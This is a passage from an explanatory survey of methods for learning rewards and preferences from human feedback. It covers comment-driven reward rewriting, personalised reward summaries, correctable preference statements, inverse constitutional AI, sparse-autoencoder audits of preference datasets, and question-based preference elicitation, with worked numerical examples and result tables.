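| Eureka with a metric | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback raised the score in all six comparisons, by between 46 and 123 points. By the formula, people would choose the policy with human feedback 57% of the time after a 46-point gain and 67% of the time after a 123-point gain. The votes and comments replaced the metric and the automatic report at the same time, so the results don't show whether the votes or the comments helped. Hazra and colleagues also ran each set-up with only two random seeds.

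The driving reward only partly carried over to new surroundings. When Hazra and colleagues used it to train a new policy in a different landscape with similar traffic, the car lasted 1,146 of 1,500 steps on average, compared with 759 for Eureka's reward. In heavier traffic, it lasted 135 of 1,000 steps, compared with 99 for Eureka's. A human driver completed both courses. The researchers suspect that the policy's vision sometimes misses oncoming cars, and a better reward wouldn't fix that.

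The method takes a lot of people's time and computing. Ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs per generation, or 1,400 comparisons over seven generations. Training one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 A100 processors.

REvolve also pools its evaluators' votes. A passenger who gets carsick and one who is late for work may cast opposite votes, and the final reward may suit neither.

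### Comments applied too widely

A comment about one situation can change behaviour in others. If the family complains that the robot bangs the plates, GPT-4 might add a penalty for every impact, which would make the robot put down cushions as slowly as plates.

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024, *RLVF*) studied this problem in language models. When they put comments such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" in the prompt, the model also followed them where they didn't apply.

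Before any training, their method, C3PO, uses GPT-4 to work out where a comment applies. GPT-4 writes prompts that the comment should affect and similar-looking prompts that it shouldn't. For example, if a user wants code without explanations in answer to Python questions, the comment should affect a request for a basic queue class in Python but not a question about which C++ libraries are good for trees. The researchers also add a fixed set of unrelated prompts, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.

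The model that received the comment answers all these prompts as it normally would. It then revises its answers to the relevant prompts so that they follow the comment. Training minimises

loss = preference loss on relevant prompts + λ₁ × imitation loss on unrelated prompts + λ₂ × imitation loss on similar-looking prompts

The preference loss makes the revised answers more likely than the originals. The imitation losses, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, keep the model close to its original answers everywhere else.

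Nobody writes a reward function here, but the comment still defines one. Stephan and colleagues show that the pairs of original and revised answers fit the Bradley–Terry model with the reward

r(answer) = log (probability of the answer after revision / probability of the answer before)

If the model is four times as likely to give an answer when it revises using the comment, the reward for that answer is log 4, or about 1.39. The reward is 0 if the comment doesn't change how likely the answer is.

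C3PO followed comments about as well as a model with the comments in its prompt, and reduced overgeneralisation by 30%. It depends on GPT-4 correctly guessing the scope of a comment. Only the user knows whether the rule about emojis also covers the boss's deputy, and C3PO doesn't ask. GPT-4 must also guess the scope of a comment when it rewrites reward code, but Eureka and REvolve have no step that checks the guess. The person finds out whether it was right by watching a video of the next policy, but only if the video shows a situation where the guess matters, such as one with a cushion.

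### A summary that the reward model reads

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score whoever reads it. This fails when people want opposite things. In Pets, a test dataset, half the users prefer to talk about dogs and half about cats, so no single set of scores can suit both groups. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization), a method that gives the reward model a short text about the user along with each answer.

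One language model, the summariser, reads what is available about the user, such as past conversations or choices, and writes a summary z. A second language model, the reward model, uses this summary to score answers, so the score r(a) in the Bradley–Terry formula becomes r(a, z).

Nam and colleagues have no example summaries for the summariser to copy, so they use reinforcement learning to train it to write summaries that help the reward model predict the user's choices. The summariser's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the user chose.

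Suppose a user who has asked about flats and vets chooses an answer about cats over one about dogs. Given the summary "has asked about flats and vets", the reward model may score the two answers equally. It then gives the user's choice a probability of 50%, and the summariser receives a reward of log 0.5, or −0.69. Given the summary "prefers to talk about cats", the reward model might score the cat answer 3 points higher, which gives a probability of 95% and a reward of −0.05. Training makes summaries like the second one more likely.

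Training alternates between the two models. The algorithm samples a batch of users and choices, has the summariser write summaries, and updates the summariser while the reward model stays fixed. It then updates the reward model on these summaries, using the usual loss for predicting choices, and repeats the process with a new batch. This teaches the summariser which details the reward model can use, and trains the reward model to use them. Each reward model update also changes the summariser's rewards, and Nam and colleagues chose proximal policy optimisation (PPO) partly because it copes well with such changes.

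They also tested simpler methods. Summaries from models without this training, including GPT-4, often missed key details. Such a model may describe what the user talked about rather than what kind of answer the user likes. Giving the reward model the user's full history instead of a summary worked less well when the topic changed.

According to Nam and colleagues, PLUS improved the accuracy of the reward model by 11% to 77% over a standard one. The gain probably depends on how much users disagree, because a standard model can be right only about half the time when they split evenly. With new users and topics, PLUS was 25% better than the best earlier method for personalised reward models.

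The summaries can also be added to another language model's prompt, with no further training of that model. Nam and colleagues did this with PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. With the summaries in its prompt, GPT-4o gave answers that won 72% of comparisons against its default answers. The default answers were written without any information about the user, so this result mainly shows that some personalisation is better than none.

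A summary can lose the conditions attached to a preference. Suppose a user wants short work emails but long personal ones, and the summary reads "prefers short emails". If one in ten of her choices concerns personal emails, the reward model does best with this summary by predicting "short" with 90% confidence, for an average loss of 0.33. Including the condition could bring the loss close to zero, so training favours a summary that has it. If only one choice in a hundred concerns personal emails, leaving out the condition adds only 0.06 to the average loss. The rare case may matter most to her, for instance when she writes to a grieving friend, but it affects the loss only in proportion to how often it comes up. If she has never written a personal email with the system's help, the summariser has no evidence of the condition.

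Nam and colleagues point out that a short summary is easy for the user to review and edit, so she could add the condition herself. But her edit might have less effect than she expects, because the reward model has learned from the summariser's wording, and training rewards summaries that predict choices even if they describe the user inaccurately. One way to test an edit is to check which answers it moves up or down.

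### Statements that people can correct

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, July 2026) presents a method in which corrections are central. The method addresses the problem that a choice doesn't reveal the reason for it. A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but the choice also fits a preference for names that come earlier in the alphabet. A person knows to ignore the alphabetical explanation, but a standard preference model lacks the background knowledge to rule it out. It represents each option as a long list of numbers (an embedding). The paper's embeddings contain 4,096 numbers, each with its own weight, and a few dozen choices can't determine that many weights.

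The method uses a language model to find a small set of dimensions that plausibly matter to people:

1. The system samples 100 pairs of options from a collection, such as 100 films. Some pairs are similar and others very different.
2. For each pair, the language model writes five reasons to choose each option, which makes 1,000 reasons in total.
3. The model groups the reasons into themes and condenses these into 10 or 15 dimensions. Each has a name and a description of its low and high ends.
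4. The model compares options on each dimension, for instance by judging which of two films has more emotional depth. A Bradley–Terry model turns these judgements into a score for every option.
5. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the embedding that best predicts the scores.

For films, the ten dimensions include emotional depth, humour, suspense and suitability for families. The system can now describe the difference between two films with ten numbers, u, and has to learn only ten weights, θ, for each person.

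After each choice, the system shows the person what it would infer about three of the dimensions on which the options differ most, in statements such as "You love emotional depth". In one version of the method, the person affirms or removes each statement. In the other, the person can change it to any of five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" to "love". The system averages these answers into a list of stated weights, θ̄, and finds the θ that minimises

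−Σ log σ(±u·θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the sign is plus if the person chose the first option and minus if they chose the second. The first term is the usual loss for predicting choices. The λ term keeps the weights small, and the μ term pulls them towards what the person said. A larger μ gives statements more influence relative to choices.

Suppose someone picks a film that is one unit more emotional and one unit older than the alternative. The formula treats the two differences alike, so the choice alone gives both dimensions the same weight. With λ = 0.1, a value chosen for this example, each weight is 1.06.

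The person then keeps the statement about emotional films and removes the one about old films, which now counts as zero. The system scales the stated weights to the same overall length as the weights from the choice, which gives 1.50 for emotion and 0 for age. With μ = 1, the new weights are 1.51 for emotion and 0.15 for age. Age keeps a small weight because the choice is still weak evidence for it.

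If the person next has to choose between an emotional new film and an unemotional old one, the original weights cancel out and give each film a 50% chance of being chosen. The corrected weights raise the emotional film's chance to 80%.

Age is an invented dimension here and isn't among the ten that the system found for films, so someone who chooses films by how old the films are couldn't express that preference. Restricting the model to a short list of dimensions excludes many silly explanations, but can also exclude a true one.

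### Corrections that people like and corrections that help

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and one with 449 who chose films. Each participant made 20 choices. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group only made choices, another also affirmed or removed statements, and the third also adjusted the statements' levels. The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the person's other choices.

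In the group that only made choices, the ten discovered dimensions predicted better than ten random directions in the embedding, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films, but random directions are a weak comparison. Principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which options vary most, regardless of their meaning, did about as well as the discovered dimensions on films and somewhat worse on dilemmas. Naming the dimensions therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but it didn't improve accuracy on films.

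The table shows what the corrections added to the discovered dimensions. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points. The effect size is the average change divided by how much the change varied between participants. Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The last column shows how strongly participants preferred a summary of their preferences based on their corrections over one based on their choices alone, and zero means no preference.

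| Task and type of correction | Accuracy, tuned settings | Effect size | Accuracy, live settings | Preference for corrected summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | 0.39 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, adjust the level | +2.3 | 0.17 | +1.1 | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 | −0.08 | +0.1 | +1.07 |
| Films, adjust the level | +2.6 | 0.24 | +0.5 | +1.37 |

For the tuned results, the researchers chose settings such as μ after the experiment, fitting them to some participants' data and testing them on other participants' data. This is a fair test, but anyone using the method in a new area would need a pilot study to find good settings. With the settings used during the experiment, which gave the statements more influence, only the gain of 1.8 points was statistically significant.

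Participants preferred the corrected summaries in all four groups, about twice as strongly on films as on dilemmas. These summaries came from the live settings, under which corrections made no detectable difference to accuracy on films. Participants still rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate in all four groups. A likely reason is that people recognised themselves in the profile that contained their own statements.

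A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that a reward describes that person correctly. A viewer may accept a summary that reads well and repeats what he has said, even if it predicts his choices no better than before. The experiments measure accuracy by choices, however, which isn't the only possible standard. A viewer who says he loves serious drama and picks a comedy every evening may be wrong about himself, or he may be describing the viewer he would like to be. In the formula, μ determines whether a film recommender serves his choices or the taste he describes.

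Corrections helped less as the system saw more choices, so they may be most useful for new users, whose preferences the system would otherwise have to guess.

It is less clear how well the method would work for chatbot answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues found 15 dimensions for them, including conciseness, structure and depth, but these covered only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 15% for the ten film dimensions. The chatbot dimensions also overlapped more with one another than the film dimensions did. If a user removes "You love structure" but keeps "You love clarity", the clarity dimension may still capture part of the preference she removed. The researchers didn't test the chatbot dimensions with people.

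## Summarising many people's choices as written principles

A company that trains a chatbot on the choices of thousands of strangers needs to know what the chatbot would learn from those choices. Nobody has time to read tens of thousands of pairs of long answers, but language models can condense the choices into a short list of principles, such as "select the more polite output". Unlike a rubric, which covers a single prompt, the list has to account for choices across a whole dataset. Although a film viewer can check a summary of his own taste, the company can't ask all those strangers to check the list.

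### Constitutional AI in reverse

In Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, a language model judges answers by a list of written principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgements and look for the principles. They want the list c that maximises

agreement(people's choices, a judge model's choices when it follows c)

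with at most n principles. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the judge model picks the same answer as the person, so guessing gives about 50%. The limit on n keeps the list readable and prevents the method from writing a new principle for every pair.

Nobody can search all possible lists, so the method (ICAI) takes a shortcut in five steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model sees one pair of answers and the person's choice, and suggests principles that would explain it. It does this separately for each pair.
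2. **Cluster.** The system converts the suggestions into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. **Remove duplicates.** It keeps one suggestion from each group, picked at random.
4. **Test.** A judge model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or isn't relevant.
5. **Filter.** The system drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices and those relevant to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top n.

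Suppose there are 200 pairs. A principle about numbered lists is relevant to 60 of them and right on 40, so its net score is 40 − 20 = 20. A principle about friendliness is relevant to 150 and right on 80, so its net score is 10. A principle about hashtags is right on all five pairs where it is relevant, but the filter drops it because those five are only 2.5% of the 200.

Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on 30 artificial pairs that followed three rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced 87% of the choices when given the resulting principles. It reproduced only 52% when the researchers skipped testing and filtering and picked principles at random from the clusters. A language model's first guesses at why someone chose an answer are therefore of little use until someone checks them against other choices.

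The next test used human choices from AlpacaEval, with 65 pairs for writing the principles and 65 new pairs for checking them. GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without the principles as with them. High agreement on ordinary data can therefore come from the judge model's own preferences.

To separate the two, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in the dataset. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with them. Even this result may overstate how much the list contained. The researchers suspect that a few contrary principles can lead a model to reverse its judgements generally, including those that no principle covers. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, an early sign that a list's effect depends on the model using it.

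### Coverage and accuracy

Two numbers describe how well a single principle fits a dataset. *Coverage* is the share of pairs to which the principle applies. *Accuracy* is the share of those pairs in which it favours the answer the person chose. The numbered-list principle above has a coverage of 60/200, or 30%, and an accuracy of 40/60, or 67%.

Findeis and colleagues used these measures to look for unwanted preferences. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out suspicious ones by hand, and had GPT-4o-mini test them on about 13,000 pairs. The pairs came from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on two chatbots' answers. The table gives the accuracy of four principles, with coverage in brackets.

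| "Select the response that…" | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |
| is overly general and vague | 30% (16%) | 27% (10%) | 26% (23%) |

An accuracy below 50% means people tended to choose the other answer. PRISM's annotators leaned towards neutral answers, while Chatbot Arena's visitors leaned against them, so a developer who wants a neutral chatbot would get different results from the two datasets.

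ICAI's ranking combines the two measures. As a share of all pairs, a principle's net score is

coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1)

On PRISM, the principle about length scores 0.97 × 0.15 = 0.15, while the one about numbered lists scores 0.18 × 0.43 = 0.08. The ranking therefore puts a weak tendency that applies to almost all pairs above a strong one that applies to about a sixth of them.

Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles only correlate with the choices. People may have picked longer answers because they were more complete, but a reward model trained on those choices could still learn to reward length.

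### Finding the patterns before naming them

ICAI begins with a language model's guesses about individual pairs, so it can miss a pattern that is hard to see in any single pair. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) looks for statistical patterns first, then uses a language model to name them.

They convert both answers in each pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. The result is a list of 1,536 numbers that represents how the answers differ, but a reader can't interpret it. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild this list from a few features.

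The autoencoder's features are like a panel of 32 dials for describing the difference between any two dishes, where each description may use only about four dials. To describe thousands of pairs, the dials must stand for common differences, such as saltiness. The autoencoder learns its dials from the data, without any labels. The direction a dial is turned shows which of the two answers has more of the feature.

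GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model uses this description to mark which answer has more of the feature in each of 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these marks correlate with the feature's values.

In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Movva, Milli and colleagues report that about 20 of the 32 features pass this check on average, but only five pass when the features come from principal components analysis. In the work by Wojtowicz and colleagues, that technique predicted film choices about as well as named dimensions did, so features can be useful for prediction and still be hard to put into words.

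None of these steps uses people's choices, so a developer can run them before paying anyone to vote. The features show what a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair contain numbered lists, for example, the votes can't show whether people like lists. Annotators for PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to discuss values with a chatbot. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and differed more in content.

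The last step brings in the choices. For each feature, a regression estimates

P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ converts the sum into a probability. A positive β means that people tend to choose the answer with more of the feature, after allowing for length. The table converts some of these estimates into changes in how often an answer wins, in percentage points. HH-RLHF is a dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic, and the Reddit data come from votes on comments.

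| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
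| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF contain opposite preferences on harmful requests. Developers often mix several datasets for training, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

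These features capture part of what a reward model learns. Across five datasets, they achieved an average of 67% of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing. The figure was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF.

Movva and colleagues also compared their ten strongest features on each of five datasets with ten principles from ICAI. In separate tests, 43 of their 50 features and 28 of ICAI's 50 principles were statistically significant predictors of people's choices. ICAI's ten principles for Chatbot Arena missed the votes for unsafe answers and the preference for formatting. However, Findeis and colleagues found a preference for numbered lists there when they tested 400 candidates, so ICAI may miss some preferences because its final list is short. When Movva and colleagues tested both sets together, 21 of ICAI's principles were still significant, so an auditor could reasonably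 use both methods.

### When principles conflict

When principles favour different answers, a further rule is needed to choose between them. Suppose a dataset of medical answers yields three principles. "Lists the symptoms that need urgent care" has an accuracy of 80%, while "is shorter" and "uses plainer language" have 60% each. Of two answers about a toddler's fever, A lists the symptoms that need urgent care and B is shorter and plainer. A majority vote selects B because two of the three principles favour it. A priority vote uses the most accurate principle that applies, which here favours A.

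The accuracies offer some guidance. If the principles make their mistakes independently and neither answer was the favourite beforehand, the odds that the person chose A are

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 1.78

which is a probability of 64%. With accuracies of 70%, 65% and 65%, the probability falls to 40%, and B becomes the better guess. But shorter answers are often plainer too, so the two principles for B may partly count the same evidence twice. A written list includes neither the accuracies nor the overlaps. A judge model that reads the list will still pick an answer, by a rule that nobody has written down.

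Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the rule for combining principles matters. They ran ICAI with each of six language models on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, and selected 30 principles in each of the 18 runs. They applied the same principles in five ways. In one, a judge model read the whole list and picked an answer. The other four combined separate verdicts, one for each principle, by majority vote, priority vote, a decision tree or a group of trees. The table shows how many human choices each method reproduced on new pairs. ICAI+ is the researchers' refined version of ICAI.

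| Rule for combining principles | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Group of trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the judge model and the majority vote picked the same answer in 73.4% of cases. Each method has to pick A or B, so when they differ, exactly one of them matches the person. The overlap can therefore be calculated from their average scores. Out of 100 choices, both methods are right on about 49 and both are wrong on about 24. The judge model alone is right on about 15 and the majority vote alone on about 11, so simple counting would have done better in many cases despite the judge model's higher overall score.

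Majority vote reproduced 69.5% of the choices used to select the principles, but its score fell by nearly nine points on new pairs, while the judge model's fell by only two. On Chatbot Arena, majority vote became less accurate beyond 20 to 30 principles because weaker principles outvoted better ones.

The decision tree did worst, and Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. A tree checks one principle at a time and follows a different branch for each verdict. It needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote over d principles exactly, where d is odd. For 29 principles, that is 16,384 end points, while reproducing a priority vote takes only 59. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to use a few principles and ignore the rest, which loses information if people's choices reflect many weak considerations.

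It is hard to tell how much of the judge model's 64.5% accuracy comes from the principles, because the results don't include a judge without them. In the earlier AlpacaEval test, a judge without principles did just as well as one with them. Clifford and colleagues argue that some of the accuracy comes from the judge model itself, which can fill gaps in the list with its own preferences.

### What refining the principles changes

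Many of the original principles were too narrow to be useful. With the model DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, at least half of the selected principles applied to about two or fewer of the 520 pairs used to find them. Their median accuracy was 100%, which is easy to achieve on two pairs. On new pairs, the average accuracy was 59%. ICAI's original 10% cut-off would have removed most of these principles, but Clifford and colleagues selected for majority-vote accuracy instead. They also tried ICAI's own ranking, which gave similar results on new pairs.

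ICAI+ tests each candidate principle on up to 100 labelled pairs as soon as a language model proposes it. In most runs, the system discards candidates with coverage below 2% or 4% or accuracy below 55%. If accuracy is between 55% and 65%, the system gives a language model examples that the principle got right and wrong, and the model rewrites the principle to fix the mistakes while keeping the correct results. On AlpacaEval, the original lists included principles such as preferring "more specific hashtags". A typical refined principle favours an answer that "provides concrete feature specifics, except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

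Averaged over the 18 runs, coverage on new pairs rose from about 17% to 50%, and the accuracy of individual principles rose from about 60% to 62%. Agreement between the judge model and the majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%. But the share of human choices that the judge model reproduced rose by only one percentage point. Coverage and accuracy measure each principle separately, and a principle that repeats what others cover adds little to the list.

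By the same calculation as before, the judge model and the majority vote are now both right on about 54 of 100 choices, up from 49, but they are still both wrong on 24. Refinement mostly helped the two methods agree on choices that one of them already got right. Some of the 24 may be impossible to predict, because people are inconsistent and sometimes choose almost at random.

The refined principles can be too general. One favours "the most correct and complete essential information", with an exception for excessive detail. It applies to almost any pair of answers, but it is close to an instruction to pick the better one, and the judge model still has to decide how much detail is excessive. An auditor would learn more about AlpacaEval from a narrower principle about numbered lists.

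Language models also interpret the same principle differently. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same principles to the same pairs. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they favoured the same answer 72.2% of the time for original principles and 73.0% for refined ones. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its detailed tables give 72.2%.) When a single model repeated the task, 80.5% of such verdicts matched, so inconsistency within models accounts for only part of the disagreement.

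Without the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, average agreement on the original principles rises to about 75%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on 79.9% of verdicts, nearly as often as a model agreed with itself. More capable models might therefore interpret principles more consistently. Until someone shows that they do, anyone who publishes a list of principles should also name the model that applied them and the rule that combined the verdicts, as Clifford and colleagues recommend.

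### Auditing a dataset and explaining it

A list that reproduces two-thirds of people's choices can still help a developer find problems in the data. For example, visitors to Chatbot Arena tended to vote against refusals. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and found that one answer correctly refused a harmful request, while the other often complied. Visitors overwhelmingly voted for the less safe answer.

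The researchers reversed the votes on 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its performance on other tests didn't drop significantly. They also recalculated the site's chatbot ratings with the reversed votes, and 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. The method found the pairs, and people decided that the votes were undesirable. An auditor can similarly look for vague principles or missing priorities by checking the pairs on which two combination rules, a judge model and a majority vote, disagree.

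Replacing the original choices with the list is much riskier. If a new reward model were trained on labels from the refined principles, about a third of those labels would differ from what people chose. The differences wouldn't be random, because the judge model's own preferences would decide the cases that the principles don't settle. Keeping the original choices would also let later researchers look for patterns that today's method missed.

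A list of principles doesn't reliably explain why people chose as they did, either. Annotators in Community Alignment tended to reject answers that mentioned sustainability, probably because those answers drifted off the subject. Movva and colleagues found this explanation by looking at the pairs. Someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got advice about renting or buying second-hand, and someone who wanted help building a first website was told about renewable energy. Indifference to the environment seems less likely, because 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could learn from these choices to penalise sustainability even when the user has asked about it.

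Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down the reasons for their choices, which allows a rough check of the features. For 60% of these explanations, a judge model found a match among the four features active for that pair. With four randomly picked inactive features instead, it found a match for 33%. The features are clearly related to the reasons people give, but many of the matches could be coincidence, and people don't always know their own reasons.

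Very different lists of principles can also fit the same choices about equally well. Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI on PRISM with two models. DeepSeek v3.1's principles included understanding the user's concern and fully embodying a character's traits, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice about cash flow. When each model used its own list to judge new pairs, DeepSeek v3.1 reproduced 65.7% of the choices and GPT-4o-mini reproduced 66.0%, so the scores give no reason to prefer either list as an account of PRISM's annotators.

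### What happens to minority preferences

A method that tries to reproduce as many choices as possible will favour the majority's preferences. Suppose 100 people each compare ten pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair uses a list and the other uses paragraphs. If 82 people always choose lists and 18 always choose paragraphs, a principle in favour of lists matches 820 choices and contradicts 180. A principle in favour of paragraphs has a net score of −640, so ICAI's filter drops it. The final set of principles therefore makes it look as if everyone preferred lists.

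An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled choices would also favour lists. The written summary omits the 180 choices for paragraphs, but the dataset still contains them, and if it records who made each one, someone can later train a personalised reward model on them. Minority choices sometimes disappear before the summary is written. In their main AlpacaEval test, Findeis and colleagues combined the votes of four annotators into one majority choice per pair before applying ICAI.

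ICAI can also drop a preference that nobody opposes. If only 4% of conversations are about religion, a principle specific to that subject can't reach the 10% cut-off, however strongly the people in those conversations agree. Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of social or cultural biases in their lists, and suggest that small datasets and a focus on broad principles may be the reason. They warn that the absence of such biases from a list doesn't prove that the dataset is free of them.

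An even split, like the one between dog and cat lovers in the Pets dataset, can disappear because the opposite effects average out to zero.

Movva and colleagues address this by estimating how much the effect of each feature varies between people. In Community Alignment, annotators differed most over whether they preferred paragraphs or lists. The coefficient for paragraphs averaged −0.37 across annotators, with a standard deviation of 0.42. If the individual coefficients follow a bell curve, a sizeable minority must be above zero, and the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. This preference also varied with age, gender and education, so a chatbot that always writes lists would suit some groups less well than others.

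Adjusting only this feature for each person, and keeping the average for the others, improved predictions slightly. With 16 conversations per person, AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy, rose by about one percentage point. Movva and colleagues see an advantage in adjusting so little, because a developer can let people choose their preferred format without also tailoring political content to them.

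Another option is to write a separate list of principles for each group. Findeis and colleagues did this for two groups of PRISM annotators from different regions, one that liked a particular chatbot unusually well and one that disliked another. The lists suggested that the first group wanted concise answers and the second wanted more detail. Each list reproduced its own group's choices better than the other group's. However, they had only 30 pairs from one group and 80 from the other, all chosen because they involved the chatbot that group liked or disliked. They also tested the lists on the same pairs they had used to write them. With so few choices, many lists would fit, and they warn that someone could pick the one that matches a stereotype.

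## Asking questions to find out what a person wants

When none of a person's past choices depended on a particular preference, asking may be the simplest way to learn about it. Language models can write questions on almost any subject and adapt each one to the previous answer. The hard parts are choosing questions whose answers matter and judging how far to trust what people say.

### Generative active task elicitation

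Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, introduced an approach that they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). A language model questions a person for a few minutes. A language model then reads the transcript and predicts what the person would think of new cases. They tried three kinds of question:

- **Invented examples.** The model makes up a case and asks for a verdict, such as whether the person would read an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine".
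- **Yes-or-no questions.** The model asks about a general preference, such as whether the person enjoys reading about health and wellness.
- **Open questions.** The model asks, for instance, which hobbies the person enjoys and why.

Active learning, an older technique, also picks informative examples for a person to label, but it has to pick them from an existing collection, whereas in GATE the model writes its own.

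GPT-4 did both jobs in the experiments. To get a question, the researchers gave it a description of the task, the transcript so far and an instruction to ask whatever would reveal the most new information. They left the choice of question to GPT-4.

The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles people want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Each participant spent five minutes with one method and then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 used the transcript to estimate the probability that the participant would say yes to each case. GPT-4's score for each case was the probability it had given to the participant's actual answer. If it gave an article 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant wanted to read it and 0.2 when they didn't.

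Li and colleagues measured how much this score improved on the score for GPT-4's guesses before any interaction. They also calculated the area under the curve of improvement over the five minutes, which favours methods that learn quickly. If two methods both end with an improvement of 0.1, the one that reaches it in the first minute has the larger area.

The study mainly compared GATE with asking participants to write a paragraph about their preferences. GATE beat the paragraph in 6 of 10 settings on the absolute measure and in 7 of 10 on the time-adjusted one, though not always by a statistically significant margin. (Three kinds of question and three subjects make nine settings, and the main text doesn't explain the tenth.) Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph on every subject, but the study had too few participants to establish this for the moral questions. For articles, GATE also did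 significantly better than asking people to label existing articles. Participants generally found GATE no more mentally demanding than writing the paragraph.

Participants could answer as fully as they liked, and some gave reasons that a click wouldn't have recorded. One participant had no problem with someone stealing bread from a large corporation to feed their family, but said that stealing to get back at the corporation would be wrong.

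For email addresses, the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. This may be noise, but some participants also stated rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted "user@domain.edu". A reward function that enforced the written rule would have penalised an address this person considered fine. Only questions about invented examples led to significantly better predictions than no information for this subject. This fits the idea that concrete cases help people who don't know their own rules, although one result can't establish it.

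Answering questions might also change what people want. Li and colleagues compared the final judgements of participants who had answered GPT-4's questions with those of participants who had written a paragraph instead. Roughly the same proportion of each group said yes to each test case, which makes a large shift in one direction unlikely. But the comparison wouldn't reveal shifts in opposite directions that cancel out. Writing a paragraph might also have changed people's preferences, since it too made them think about the subject.

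The transcript and GPT-4 together work much like a reward function, because they give a number to any new article or email address. But Li and colleagues only tested these predictions and didn't use them to train a policy.

### Expected information gain

GATE prompts a language model for the most informative question without defining "informative". The statistician D. V. Lindley proposed a definition in 1956 for choosing between experiments, and several later systems apply it to questions about preferences.

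The definition measures uncertainty by entropy. If a person's preferences could fit several profiles, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one profile is certain, and highest when all profiles are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after the answer:

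EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | q) H(θ | y, q)

Here θ is the person's profile, y is an answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers.

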